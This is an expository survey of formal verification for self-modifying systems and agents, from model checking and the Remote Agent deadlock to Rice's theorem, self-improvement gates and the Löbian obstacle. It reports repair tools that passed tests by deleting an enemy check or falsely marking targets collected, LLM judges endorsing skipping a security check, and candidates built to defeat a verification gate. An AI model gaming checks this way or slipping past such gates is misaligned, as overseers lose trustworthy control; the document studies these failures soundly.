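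*Verification and Validation and Artificial Intelligence* (Menzies and Pecheur, 2004) describes model checking, a method of proof by exhaustive search. A program explores every state a system can reach and looks for one that violates a stated property. A state is a complete snapshot of the system, including the value of every variable and the point each component has reached in its work. If the program finds a violation, it returns the exact steps that led there. If it finishes the search without finding one, the property holds.

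The number of joint states can grow exponentially with the number of components, a problem engineers call state explosion. If each of the maintenance agent's 20 components can be in ten states, together they have up to 10^20 joint states. At a billion states per second, a search over ten of these components would take up to ten seconds, and a search over all 20 would take up to about 3,200 years. That search would cover only one of the agent's 3.5 billion configurations, each of which has its own set of states.

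In practice many joint states are unreachable, and model checkers can skip others. For instance, when two components take steps that don't affect each other, the order makes no difference, so the checker needs to follow only one order. Abstraction reduces the search most, by replacing the full model with a simpler one that leaves out details irrelevant to the property. Menzies and Pecheur divide the work of model checking into writing the model and the property, running the search, and rewriting the model until the search can finish. If engineers simplify too much, the model may no longer contain the fault they are looking for.

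### The Remote Agent deadlock

NASA's Remote Agent, an AI system that controlled the Deep Space 1 spacecraft during a trial in May 1999, shows what model checking can find and miss. In *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, Havelund, Lowry and colleagues describe analysing parts of the system twice.

In 1997 they checked the core of the Executive, the subsystem that runs the spacecraft's tasks. They reduced about 3,000 lines of code to a 500-line model with only a few tasks. Building the model took 12 person-weeks and checking it took about one more, though each search ran for at most 20 seconds and covered no more than 200,000 states. They found five errors, four of which arose because tasks running at the same time could interrupt each other at unexpected moments.

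One of these was in a task that watches for changes on the spacecraft and sleeps when there is nothing to do. So that it doesn't miss changes while it is busy, it compares a running count of events with the count it last saw. The fault needs three steps:

1. The watching task compares the counts and finds them equal, so there is nothing new.
2. Before it falls asleep, something changes. The count goes up and a wake-up signal goes out, but the signal has no effect on a task that is still awake.
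3. The task falls asleep anyway, because it has already made its comparison, and the change goes unnoticed.

The remedy is to make the comparison and the falling asleep one step that nothing can interrupt.

Two years later, the same pattern stopped the Remote Agent in space. It took control of Deep Space 1 on 17 May 1999, and by the next morning it had frozen with 70% of its objectives complete. Two tasks were each waiting for a signal that only the other could send, which is called a deadlock. Menzies and Pecheur note that a year of extensive testing had missed the fault, and Havelund and colleagues put the system-level tests alone at over 300 hours. Testing had exposed between 100 and 200 other bugs over 18 months, but testers couldn't control the timing of the tasks, and the fault occurred only with very unlikely timing.

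The 1997 analysis missed this error because programmers wrote the faulty code after the analysis had ended, in a different part of the Executive. The analysts were evaluating a method and had neither the job nor the resources to check everything. Each time a self-modifying system accepts a change, its verifiers likewise have to deal with code that didn't exist when they did their analysis.

After the failure, Havelund and colleagues gave themselves a weekend to find the cause without help from the flight team, which already knew it. One group read the code and picked out about 700 suspicious lines. Another modelled those lines and found the deadlock with a model checker. This is good evidence that model checking can confirm a suspected fault quickly, but weaker evidence that it would have found the fault unprompted, because people in both groups recognised the pattern from 1997. The flight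 team had written a patch, but those running the mission decided against sending it to the spacecraft, partly because nobody had tested it enough.

The analysts had simplified their 1997 model informally, without proving that it kept all of the program's errors. The errors they found were real, but a clean result would not have guaranteed that the program was error-free. They later built a tool that simplifies more carefully. In the Remote Agent code, it replaced the event counts, which can grow without limit, with true-or-false facts such as whether two counts are equal. The simplified program can do everything the original can, and possibly more. If it never breaks a property, neither does the original, though the extra behaviours may cause false alarms.

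### Checking many configurations in one run

Different configurations of a system usually share most of their code, so checking each one separately repeats a lot of work. *Feature-Aware Verification* (Apel, Speidel and colleagues, 2011) avoids this by putting every optional feature into one program, with a true-or-false variable that switches each feature on or off. A single run of a model checker then covers all valid combinations of features.

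They tried it on an email program that can encrypt, decrypt and automatically forward messages. The encryption feature's specification requires that a message that arrives encrypted never leave as plain text. Suppose Alice sends Bob an encrypted message, and Bob's program decrypts it and forwards it to Carol. If Bob has no encryption key for Carol, the message goes out in plain text. The model checker found this conflict even though the encryption feature's specification doesn't mention forwarding and the programmer who wrote the forwarding feature didn't have to consider encryption. It also found all the other known interactions in the program from specifications that were just as local.

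This is encouraging for systems that keep gaining components, because nobody has to rewrite the old specifications for each new one. The method saves the most time when few combinations violate their specifications. However, the model checker still needs all the code in one place, and it has to run on the whole program again each time a component is added.

### Assume–guarantee reasoning

To avoid searching the whole system, engineers can prove something about each component separately and then combine the results. Each component gets an assumption about what the others may do and a guarantee about what it will do itself. Nafz, Seebach and colleagues (2010), in *A Formal Framework for Compositional Verification of Organic Computing Systems*, give a version of this rule for systems that reorganise themselves after a failure. Write R_i for the assumption of component i, G_i for its guarantee,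 and R and G for the assumption and guarantee of the whole system. The rule has three premises:

- Every step that meets G_i also meets G and satisfies the assumptions of all the other components.
- Each R_i is transitive, so that several permitted steps in a row amount to one permitted step.
- Every step that the outside world may take under R satisfies every component's assumption.

$$\frac{G_i \Rightarrow G \wedge \bigwedge_{j \neq i} R_j \qquad R_i \text{ transitive} \qquad R \Rightarrow \bigwedge_i R_i}{(R_1 \rhd G_1) \parallel \dots \parallel (R_n \rhd G_n) \;\Rightarrow\; (R \rhd G)}$$

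The vertical bars mean that the components run side by side. The triangle means that if the assumption has held up to some step, the guarantee holds up to the step after it. This extra step prevents a circular argument, in which each component meets its guarantee only because the other one does. A component can break its guarantee only after something else has violated its assumption.

For example, the maintenance agent's database skill makes a backup before each upgrade so that it can undo the upgrade if it fails. The agent's job scheduler frees disk space by counting the backups and deleting the oldest if there is more than one. Let b be the number of backups before a step and b′ the number after it.

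| | Assumes about others' steps | Guarantees about its own steps |
|---|---|---|
| Database skill | If b ≥ 1, then b′ ≥ 1 | b′ ≥ b |
| Job scheduler | b′ ≥ b | If b ≥ 1, then b′ ≥ 1 |
| Whole system | b′ = b | If b ≥ 1, then b′ ≥ 1 |

The scheduler keeps its guarantee because no other component deletes a backup between the scheduler's count and its deletion. The database skill keeps its guarantee because it only adds backups. Each component's guarantee is the other's assumption, and both guarantees imply the guarantee for the whole system. All the assumptions are transitive, and a step that leaves b unchanged satisfies them all. The rule then proves that once there is a backup, there will always be one.

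Now suppose the agent revises the database skill to save space. After a successful upgrade, the skill deletes the backup it has just made, provided it counts more than one. If the skill runs alone, it never removes the last backup. But if there are two backups and the scheduler and the skill count them at the same time, the scheduler deletes the older one, the skill deletes the newer one, and none is left. The gap between counting the backups and deleting one is the same kind of fault that froze the Remote Agent.

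The scheduler's code hasn't changed, and its proof still holds if nothing else deletes backups. That assumption is now false, so the first premise fails. One repair is to make counting and deleting in both components a single step that nothing can interrupt. Somebody then has to prove both components' guarantees again and check them against the other components' assumptions. The remaining 18 components need no new proofs as long as the new guarantees still satisfy their assumptions.

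For 20 components, the rule requires 20 proofs and 380 comparisons between one component's guarantee and another's assumption, because each of the 190 pairs is compared in both directions. Changing one component normally requires one new proof and at most 38 comparisons, which is far less to check than 10^20 states. Nafz and colleagues point out that the comparisons are fairly simple because they concern single steps, not long sequences of events. But the method depends on somebody having written down the right assumptions, and the telephone features and WordPress plugins failed because of assumptions that nobody had written down.

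### Which proofs a self-repair breaks

There may not be time to redo proofs while a system is running. *Embedding Verification Awareness in Self-Repairing Systems* (2019), a University of Tulsa study for the US Air Force, therefore looked for a quick way to predict which proofs a planned repair would break. Its method records the facts each proof relies on and checks the repair against them.

The main example is a small program that moves a traveller around a grid. The traveller must keep its fuel between a minimum and a maximum, must never enter an enemy's square, and must move whenever it can. The proof of the last requirement uses seven smaller results, one of which is that the list of valid moves never contains the current square. If the program detects a problem with its fuel line, one possible repair halves the maximum fuel. The traveller may then be carrying more fuel than the new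 maximum, which breaks the fuel proof and the movement proof that depends on it.

Another repair makes the traveller wait for five moves by emptying its list of valid moves. It breaks no proof, because the traveller is required to move only when the list contains something. A repair that emptied the list forever would also break no proof, so the requirement does not guarantee that the traveller will keep moving.

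The strictness of a requirement also matters, because looser requirements still hold after more changes but guarantee less. In another of the study's examples, a sensor sends readings to a cloud database. After a repair, the system stores readings locally while the connection is down and uploads them afterwards. This violates a requirement that each step add exactly the latest reading to the database, because the first upload after an interruption also adds the backlog. It doesn't violate a requirement that every reading eventually arrive.

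The method can warn that a proof no longer applies, but it doesn't supply a new one. It can also miss a broken proof if the repair makes a function alter variables that aren't on record for it, much as regression test selection can miss an unrecorded dependency. The researchers tried the obvious alternative, which is to run a model checker after every repair. This took less than half a second with a simplified model of the traveller. With the unsimplified model, state explosion exhausted the computer's memory for three of the four repairs they tried, even though the system was only a traveller on a grid.

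### Why safe parts can make an unsafe whole

A single run is enough to tell whether the agent lost its last backup, but some security properties also depend on what else the system could have done. Noninterference, for example, requires that changing the secret inputs would not change what an outsider can observe.

McLean (1994), in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*, explains why this matters for proofs. A system whose public outputs are random and independent of its secret inputs reveals nothing about those inputs. If the system is restricted so that each public output repeats the previous secret input, it publishes all its secrets. Yet every run of the restricted system was also a possible run of the original, so no single run is at fault. A change that only removes possible behaviours can therefore destroy security, although engineers usually consider such changes safe.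 The standard principle for combining component specifications doesn't cover these security properties because it applies only to properties of individual runs.

*Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (McCullough, 1988) examines what happens when secure components are connected. A system built from components that each satisfy noninterference does not always satisfy it. A standard example uses two machines that send and receive secret messages, and each later publishes whether the number it has handled is odd or even. Each machine is secure alone because it sends a random number of messages, so either answer is possible whatever it received. When the machines are connected so that they send messages only to each other and stop counting at the same moment, both count every message that passes between them. Their answers then match unless one machine has also received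 an odd number of secret messages from outside, so anyone who compares the answers learns something about those outside messages.

Later work clarified when this can happen. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that noninterference carries over if there is no feedback, meaning that no component's output can return to it through another component. They also gave a way to connect components with feedback while preserving the property. Some stricter properties survive feedback without special care, including the "restrictiveness" McCullough proposed in *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (1990) and McLean's "separability", under which any possible secret activity is compatible with any possible public activity. Rafnsson and Sabelfeld show in *Compositional Information-flow Security for Interactive Systems* that two programs can each meet the condition that several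 widely known security tools enforce, yet form an insecure system when they run side by side.

The maintenance agent has feedback nearly everywhere, because its notes affect how it does its jobs and its jobs produce new notes. Results for systems without feedback therefore apply to very little of it.

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, makes a similar point about what agents can do. The smallest case has three capabilities, u₁, u₂ and a forbidden f, and one rule, that anyone with both u₁ and u₂ can also do f. An agent with only u₁ can't reach f, and neither can an agent with only u₂, but together they can. One can find everything an agent can reach by starting with its present capabilities, adding whatever the rules allow, and repeating until nothing new appears. In Spera's travel-booking example, an agent that starts with two capabilities, understanding requests and looking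 up customer profiles, reaches all 12 capabilities, including booking flights, in five rounds.

Spera concedes that the mathematics isn't new and that security researchers have studied this kind of combination for decades. To show that it matters for agents, Spera examined 900 recorded tool-use tasks from public benchmarks and found that 42.6% contained a step that needed several earlier capabilities at once. This measures how common joint requirements are, but most of them are presumably harmless. Wang and colleagues' study of downloadable skills comes closer to measuring the risk.

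Spera also argues that better component design can't fix the problem, which is true for any method that examines components only one at a time. But if the rules are known, a designer can quickly work out everything a set of components can reach together. The designer can also remove one of the ingredients, for example by letting a skill post only text that a person has approved. Assume–guarantee reasoning also handles this case correctly, because the proof that the first agent can't reach f has to assume that nobody gives it u₂, and the second agent breaks that assumption.

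### Proofs that cover change itself

One way to avoid starting again after every change is to prove something about all the changes at once. Let I be an invariant, s₀ the system's initial version, and s → s′ any permitted change from version s to version s′. Two facts are enough to establish that every later version satisfies I:

$$I(s_0) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{for all } s, s':\;\; I(s) \,\wedge\, (s \to s') \;\Rightarrow\; I(s')$$

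Suppose the maintenance agent starts with skills that can't together reach any forbidden capability, and its gate permits a new skill only if the whole set still can't reach one. Then this stays true after any number of changes, in any order, and nobody has to examine each configuration. The conclusion depends on the gate working correctly and on no change bypassing or weakening it.

Invariants can be too strict for systems that have to survive failures, because a broken part may violate them without warning. Nafz and colleagues allow the invariant to fail temporarily, as long as the system eventually restores it or reaches a condition that excuses it from doing so. If "no solution found" is always an acceptable excuse, a repair mechanism that never finds a solution meets the requirement, but if no excuse is acceptable, the mechanism has to succeed even when there aren't enough working parts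 left. A sensible requirement accepts only some excuses, such as having no spare parts.

They also separate the part of the system that does the work from the part that reorganises it. The proof for the working part treats reorganisation as another event that may occur in that part's environment, and assumes only that it restores the invariant. Engineers can then replace the reorganising part without changing that proof, provided they prove that the replacement also restores the invariant.

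George Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) proposes that whoever supplies a program should also supply a proof that it is safe. The recipient first publishes a safety policy, such as a rule that programs may access only certain areas of memory. When a program arrives, the recipient's software derives from its code a logical formula that must be true for the program to obey the policy, then checks that the attached proof establishes that formula. Altering the code generally changes the formula, so the old proof will no longer prove it. Finding a proof can be very hard, but checking one is quick and needs only a small, fixed program.

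This suits self-modifying systems because it doesn't matter how a change came about. A language model could propose both a change and its proof, and even an unreliable or malicious model couldn't get an unsafe change past the checker. But this holds only if the policy, the software that produces the formula, and the proof checker are all correct and the agent can't change them.

Other researchers have extended the logic itself. Ordinary methods of proving programs correct assume that the code stays the same while it runs. Hongxu Cai, Zhong Shao and Alexander Vaynberg removed this assumption in *Certified Self-Modifying Code* (2007) by treating instructions as data stored in memory. A proof about a piece of code then includes the condition that its instructions are still in place, and overwriting an instruction is just a change to the data. Their work concerns programs that rewrite their own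 machine instructions, which is a much narrower problem than verifying an agent that edits its prompts.

Replacing part of a program while it runs creates a further problem, even if the old and new versions are both correct. *Verification and Uncertainties in Self-integrating System* (Esterle, Porter and Woodcock, 2021) describes a system of three verified blocks in which the first controls the other two. If engineers swap in a new version of the first block, the other two stay in whatever states the old version left them in, and nobody may have tested the new version with those states. The states also depend on when engineers make the swap, so there can be infinitely many cases to test.

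In *Specifying and Verifying the Correctness of Dynamic Software Updates* (2012), Christopher Hayden and colleagues merge the old and new versions of a program into one that can switch from the old version to the new as it runs. They then use standard tools to check the merged program against a specification of what a user should see, for example that data stored before the update is still available afterwards. They tried this on small test programs and on real updates to Redis, a widely used database. The tools detected faulty updates and took about four times as long, on average, as they did on a single version. That is a modest increase for an analysis that also covers the switch, but someone still has to specify what the user should see after each update.

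### The cost of proof

For decades, the main objection to formal proof was the amount of work it took. In *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (2009), Gerwin Klein and colleagues report that proving the seL4 kernel, roughly 8,700 lines of code, took about 20 person-years, including the tools they built for it. One new system call took a day to design and write, but updating the proof took up to a week. At a week per change, updating the proof for the 200 changes in the earlier maintenance agent example would take one person about four years.

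AI systems can now write computer-checked proofs, so this labour may shrink a lot. Software proofs involve a lot of routine reasoning, and a computer can check the result no matter who or what wrote it. If proofs come to require little enough labour, a self-modifying system could include a new one with every change, at least for the parts that have a precise specification. This would remove much of the practical objection to Necula's scheme. AI systems could also help with preparatory work, such as building the model on which Havelund and colleagues spent 12 person-weeks, although an AI-written model can leave out an important detail just as a human-written one can.

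### What cheap proof leaves unsolved

A proof is only as good as its specification, and a system that changes itself to satisfy a bad one can do so in unwelcome ways. The University of Tulsa researchers saw this when they placed an enemy in the traveller's path, so that it could no longer collect one of its targets, and ran an automatic repair tool. Of the 356 repairs they analysed, 138 passed all seven tests. Every one of the 138 did one of three things:

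- deleted the check for enemies
- marked the target as collected although the traveller had never reached it
- removed one coordinate from the map, which changed where the enemies were

The researchers had proved that the original program avoids enemies, but none of the seven tests covered this. Requiring a new proof of that property would have stopped the repairs that deleted the check, but not those that falsely marked targets as collected, because the traveller can avoid every enemy without reaching the target. Those repairs would also have satisfied a requirement that the program mark all targets as collected, so the specification has to require that the traveller visit the target's square. The map repairs are harder to rule out because they change the description of the world on which a proof would normally rely.

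Mathematicians can more easily check that they are proving the right statement. Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line, and anyone who knows some algebra can confirm that it is stated correctly. The main specification of seL4 is about 4,900 lines long, more than half the length of the code. Before anyone could verify the maintenance agent, they would have to define precisely what makes a good patch.

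Proofs about physical systems are also limited by the accuracy of the models they use. To prove that an adaptive flight controller is stable, engineers need equations for the aircraft and the air around it. Esterle and colleagues explain that digital twins, which are detailed simulations that run alongside a machine and predict its behaviour, can never be fully accurate because sensors are noisy, measurements come at intervals, the calculations are approximate, and the real surroundings may differ from those the designers expected. Engineers can allow for such errors by proving that the controller works for a whole range of conditions. They still have to measure whether the aircraft stays within that range, and reducing the work needed for a proof doesn't make this easier.

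Learned components, such as the models that caption photographs, often have no specification to prove them against. Engineers can still prove properties of the code around a model by assuming nothing about the model's output. In assume–guarantee reasoning, this means treating the model as part of an environment that may do anything. For example, if neither the model nor the code that sends data out of the maintenance agent has access to passwords, the agent can't publish a password whatever the model writes. Replacing the model would invalidate nearly every test result, but not this proof. However, the proof can only limit the damage from a bad patch. It doesn't show that the agent will produce the good patches its owner also wants.

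## What no automatic check of self-modifications can guarantee

A proof that covers all future versions of a system depends on a gate to block every change that would break the proved property. Ideally, the gate would be sound, accepting only changes that preserve the property, and complete, accepting all such changes. If a change can be any program, no automatic gate can be both, however fast its computer is. Engineers have to give up soundness or completeness, or limit the changes the system may propose.

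### Rice's theorem

Henry Rice proved in 1953 that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it returns the right weekday for every date. The same holds for any other property of what a program does, provided some programs have it and others lack it. The result doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as whether the code is under 100 lines long, which a computer can easily check.

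*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) gives the standard proof, which relies on the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will stop. Suppose somebody has a perfect checker for the weekday property and wants to know whether program M stops on input w. They write a new program that runs M on w, discards the result, and then works out weekdays correctly. If M stops, the new program has the weekday property. If M runs forever, the new program never answers. Checking the new program would therefore reveal whether M stops, so a perfect checker can't exist.

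No checker can give a definite and correct answer for every program, but one can give correct answers for a huge number of programs and return "don't know" for the rest.

### A candidate that contradicts the gate

In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) apply this kind of reasoning to gates. Their gate V is a program that receives the current agent p and a proposed replacement q, both also programs, and always halts with 1 (accept) or 0 (reject). Each agent has a true score J, which measures how good it really is and may be impossible to compute. A change is good if J(q) > J(p). To keep the proof short, they use a very simple score, which is 1 if the agent eventually halts and outputs 1 when given the input 0, and 0 otherwise.

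Suppose the current agent outputs 0, so it scores 0. The candidate q runs the gate on its own proposal and then contradicts the verdict:

$$\varphi_q(0) = 1 - V(p,q)$$

Here φ_q(0) is the output of q on input 0. If the gate accepts q, then q outputs 0 and is no better than p, so the gate has accepted a bad change. If the gate rejects q, then q outputs 1, so the gate has rejected a good change. Every gate that always halts is therefore wrong about at least one candidate.

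q needs a copy of its own code to run the gate on itself. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that a program with access to its own code exists. Programs that print their own source code are a familiar example.

The proof works for nearly any score, including success on a benchmark or expected reward, as long as the score depends only on what the agent does and some program scores higher than another. Moser and colleagues concede that, for a single gate decision, their theorem nearly restates Rice's theorem. Their version adds an explicit candidate that defeats the gate.

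The paper also presents the theorem as a formal account of evaluator hacking, in which a system learns to satisfy a check instead of serving the check's purpose. That description fits only half of the theorem, because wrongly rejecting q loses an improvement but involves no hacking. A gate that rejects every change it can't verify is safe from this kind of hacking, and the theorem shows only that such a gate must also reject some good changes.

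A sound gate must miss infinitely many good replacements for p. If it missed only finitely many, someone could add them to the gate as a list of exceptions and get a perfect gate for p, which is impossible. But the missed programs can still be a tiny share of all programs, and they may include none that anyone wants.

### Searching, flipping coins and hiding the gate

Moser and colleagues show that even finding one good change when there is one is impossible in general, although this is easier than judging every possible change and may be all an agent needs. The result holds even for a search program that can read the code of the component generating the proposals. In their counterexample, the generator proposes a program q first and then only copies of the current agent. When q runs, it runs the search program on the generator. If the search picks q, then q outputs 0 and is not an improvement.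 If the search picks anything else or ends without picking anything, then q outputs 1 and the search has missed the only improvement on the list.

Randomness doesn't help either. Suppose a gate flips coins and is wrong about any given candidate at most a third of the time. Since it always halts, it can use only finitely many sequences of coin flips on that candidate. An ordinary program could try them all and take the majority verdict, which would always be right. But the theorem shows that no such program can exist.

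That argument assumes a limit on the error for every candidate, which is a much stricter condition than a low false acceptance rate. A gate could accept only 5% of the bad changes the maintenance agent proposes and still fail completely on some strange program the agent never writes.

Keeping the gate's code secret makes it harder to build a candidate that defeats the gate, but such a candidate still exists. Moser and colleagues add that secrecy protects the gate less over time, because a proposer can learn to predict the gate's verdicts from past ones. For each state that a gate with memory can be in, there is also a candidate that defeats it.

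The theorems cover only gates that are programs, so they don't apply to a gate that consults a person. They provide no evidence either way about whether a person would judge such candidates correctly.

### What limits on time and proposals restore

The picture changes if the gate has to judge only what a candidate does within a fixed time. Let J_T be the bounded score, which is 1 if the agent stops within T steps and outputs 1, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the gate considers at most B proposals and allows T_E steps for generating each one. It can then run the current agent for T steps, do the same with every proposal, and return the first one that scores higher. The whole check takes roughly

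$$T + B\,(T_E + T)$$

steps, plus some overhead. Moser and colleagues prove that this method never returns a change that fails to raise the bounded score, and that it always finds one that does if there is one among the B proposals and all of them arrive on time.

If the maintenance agent allowed one hour for each trial, six minutes for writing each proposal, and 50 proposals, the check would take up to 56 hours. A candidate written to contradict the verdict would have to run this check inside itself, but it would run out of time after one hour and score 0, and the gate would correctly reject it. A faster way of guessing the verdict wouldn't help the candidate, because the gate scores what it does within the hour.

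The guarantee covers only the bounded score, so a patch that works for an hour but fills the disk on the third day would pass. Moser and colleagues also show that a series of accepted changes can keep raising the bounded score while the true score falls.

The limits can be large and can differ between proposals, as long as the gate can compute them in advance. Exhaustive checking may still be impractical. For an agent that interacts with its surroundings, the gate has to check every possible sequence of events. With ten possible observations at each of 20 steps, there are up to 10^20 sequences.

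### Finding more solutions and accepting more solutions

When a self-improving agent starts to solve more tasks, it may have become better at finding solutions that its checker would always have accepted, or a change in the rules may have made new solutions acceptable. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026) separates these two effects with an experiment on very small programs.

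Each program takes four or eight inputs, each 0 or 1, and combines them two at a time in a tree of operators until one output is left. Every operator is AND, OR or XOR (which gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1). All operators start as AND, and the task is to change them until the program matches a target table that lists the correct output for every possible input. The checker compares the program's outputs with the whole table, so its result is always correct.

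Lu compared two search methods. The blind method tries candidates in a fixed order. The guided method uses the same order, but each time the checker finds an input on which a candidate fails, the method skips all later candidates that also fail on that input. Lu ran both methods on every reachable target in 16 orders, for 36,864 paired runs.

| Inputs | Operators the agent may change | Reachable targets | Average checks, blind | Average checks, guided |
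|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Bottom row only | 9 | 5.00 | 2.94 |
| 4 | All | 27 | 14.00 | 4.27 |
| 8 | Bottom row only | 81 | 41.00 | 5.56 |
| 8 | All | 2,187 | 1,094.00 | 10.42 |

In the last row, guidance cut the number of checks by about 99%, but both methods reached the same 2,187 targets. New targets became reachable only when more operators were allowed to change. One such target outputs 1 when all the inputs in either half, or in both, are 1. No program with AND at the top can match it. When the first half are all 1 and the second half all 0, the correct output is 1. But all three operators turn two 0s into a 0, so the second half passes a 0 to the top, and AND gives 0.

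An incomplete gate therefore blocks some improvements no matter how good the proposer becomes. To admit them, somebody has to change the gate or the agent's permissions, and that change also needs checking.

Lu's experiment used no neural network. The counts also leave out the work the guided method does to filter its candidates, so the method saved less computing than the counts suggest. The perfect checker works only for small programs, because its truth table doubles in length with each added input and would have about 4.3 billion rows for 32 inputs.

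Lu also considers checkers that make random errors. If each run is right about a given solution at least two thirds of the time, the majority of 101 independent runs is wrong at most about 0.4% of the time. Repeating the check makes it more reliable but doesn't change which solutions it can accept. This error bound doesn't apply to several calls to the same language model, because their errors aren't independent. In Roesner and Kohno's runs, for example, three judges all endorsed skipping the security check.

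### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) sets the strictest possible standard of soundness, since a Gödel machine rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful. The machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving routine, a routine that searches for proofs, and a set of axioms. The axioms describe the hardware, the program's initial code, what is known about the environment, and the rewards. In one of Schmidhuber's example axioms, the total reward rises by 3 whenever a certain input arrives.

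The machine's goal is to maximise its utility, the total reward it can expect from now until the end of its life at time T:

$$u(s, Env) = E_\mu\left[\sum_{\tau = \text{now}}^{T} r(\tau) \;\middle|\; s, Env\right]$$

Here s is the machine's state, Env is the state of its environment, r(τ) is the reward at time τ, and E_μ is the average over the ways the environment might respond.

The search routine generates pairs of a rewriting program and a proof. It stops when a proof establishes that running the rewriting program now gives higher utility than leaving the code alone. The machine then runs that program, which may replace everything, including the search routine. Because leaving the code alone would keep open the chance of finding an even better rewrite later, a rewrite that beats this option is the best choice available, given the axioms.

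Schmidhuber acknowledges that the machine must ignore every improvement it can't prove, including those it lacks the time to prove. Moser and colleagues show that any gate of this type misses infinitely many real improvements, and they illustrate how with a simple score that gives 0 to an agent that never outputs 1. For any fixed set of true axioms, some programs never output 1 but can't be proved from those axioms never to do so. If the current agent is one of these programs, the gate can't prove that a replacement would score higher, because that would require proving that the current agent scores 0. The gate then rejects every improvement, even a program that simply outputs 1.

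Schmidhuber isn't worried that the Gödel machine must pass up useful rewrites it can't prove useful, because he thinks people can't do much either when no such proof exists. But engineers routinely accept useful changes based on tests. The Gödel machine can use some evidence of this kind, because its axioms may describe probabilities and it only has to prove that a rewrite is better on average. Someone still has to supply those probabilities at the start. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) raises this point about proof-based agents in general, and adds that AI's recent successes had come from statistical learning rather than logic.

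The axioms also have to be true. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, describe an experiment by Bird and Layzell (2002) in which a search program had to design a circuit that produces an oscillating signal. The resulting circuit used its board's tracks as a radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. Hardware axioms that described only the circuit's intended connections would have left out the radio, so proofs based on them would have been wrong about what the circuit does.

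### The Löbian obstacle

A system that relies on proofs faces a further difficulty when replacing itself with another system that relies on proofs. Suppose the maintenance agent acts only if a proof system T proves the action safe, and it is considering a successor that would follow the same rule. Because the successor is supposed to be better at the job, the agent can't predict everything the successor will do, only that T will have proved each of its actions safe. To approve the successor in the obvious way, the agent would have to prove, using T, that whatever T proves safe really is safe.

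Löb's theorem, from 1955, rules this out. Write □φ for "T proves φ" and T ⊢ φ for the fact that T does prove it. Then

$$\text{if } T \vdash (\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi), \text{ then } T \vdash \varphi$$

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) explains that a proof system T can prove "if T proves this statement, then it is true" only when T can already prove the statement. If T could prove "if T proves this action safe, then it is safe" for every action, it would therefore prove every action safe, including the dangerous ones.

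The proof uses a self-referential sentence L, which states "if T proves L, then φ".

1. If T proves L, it can also prove that it has proved L, and from these two facts it can prove φ. T can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves "if T proves L, then T proves φ".
2. By assumption, T also proves "if T proves φ, then φ".
3. Together these give "if T proves L, then φ". This is L, so T has now proved L.
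4. T can prove that it has done so, and φ follows.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this problem the Löbian obstacle in a 2013 draft, which Yudkowsky announced as *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. Soares and Fallenstein call the wider subject, how to reason reliably about agents more intelligent than oneself, "Vingean reflection". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute released their report devoted to it in January 2015 (MIRI 2015).

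One way around the obstacle is to give the successor a weaker proof system, since a stronger system can prove a weaker one sound. But the successor's own successor then needs an even weaker one, and after enough generations the proof system is too weak to reason with. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found ways to avoid this decline, but by their own account these only partly solved the underlying puzzle. They also left open how a self-modifying agent should make decisions when it reasons with probabilities.

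*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests letting the new agent think but not act. The old agent then has to judge only the conclusions the new one reaches, rather than trust them all in advance. For a machine that rewrites itself, this could mean that it must leave some of its code unchanged.

Another approach weakens the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) lists three standard rules of reasoning about knowledge and belief that, together with self-referential sentences, lead to Löb's theorem. One of them lets a reasoner who knows something conclude that they know it. The paper proposes two logics that avoid the obstacle and that it considers suitable for rational agents. But an agent using these logics can't draw every conclusion about its own beliefs that the standard logics allow.

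An agent can also rely on evidence weaker than proof. Demski's *Understanding Trust* (2025) studies agents that maximize expected utility and sketches basic results on which of their properties persist over time. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* describes it as plausible that a system that estimates how likely statements are could trust its own estimates. But new arguments can overturn an estimate, so a check based on estimates may accept a bad change.

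The easiest solution for the maintenance agent is to leave its proof checker unchanged. If every change has to come with its own proof, as in proof-carrying code, nobody needs to approve a successor based on proofs it hasn't found yet. However, the agent can then never improve its own checker. That seems a minor limitation today, since a proof checker is a short program that seldom needs changing.

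### Whether a changing system can be verified

Gumbau Mezquita draws a much stronger conclusion from Rice's theorem, arguing that an AI system can have lasting, automatically certified safety only if its behaviour has stopped changing, and that therefore no truly general AI can have it.

In the argument, self-modification is a rule Φ that turns each program x into its next version, Φ(x). The central theorem is that, under certain assumptions, no algorithm can identify all the programs whose safety status the update leaves unchanged, meaning that both versions are safe or both are unsafe. One assumption is that the update makes at least one safe program unsafe. The theorem is correct and follows directly from Rice's theorem.

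Gumbau Mezquita then infers that no algorithm can take a program already known to be safe and decide whether its next version will be safe. This doesn't follow, and the paper's own example is a counterexample. There, a program counts as safe if it gives an answer for every input, and the update cuts each program down so that it answers at most one input. The next version is therefore never safe, so an algorithm that always answers "unsafe" is correct for every program. The theorem still holds here, but only because it is hard to tell whether the original program was safe, and the conclusion is about programs for which this is already known.

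For some other update rules, whether the updated program stays safe is undecidable. Suppose each safe program always outputs a fixed number n, and the update replaces it with one that waits for the nth program on a list of all programs to stop before it answers. Predicting whether the new version is safe would require solving the halting problem. So an update rule can make safety unpredictable, but this doesn't show that every rule that keeps changing a system will.

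Gumbau Mezquita also concedes that the theorem may no longer apply if engineers limit the system to a small, fixed set of permitted changes, and notes that this gives up some capacity for self-improvement. A system can keep changing its behaviour indefinitely within such limits and still be certified safe. For example, the maintenance agent could keep adding skills while a proof guarantees that none of them can reach a password.

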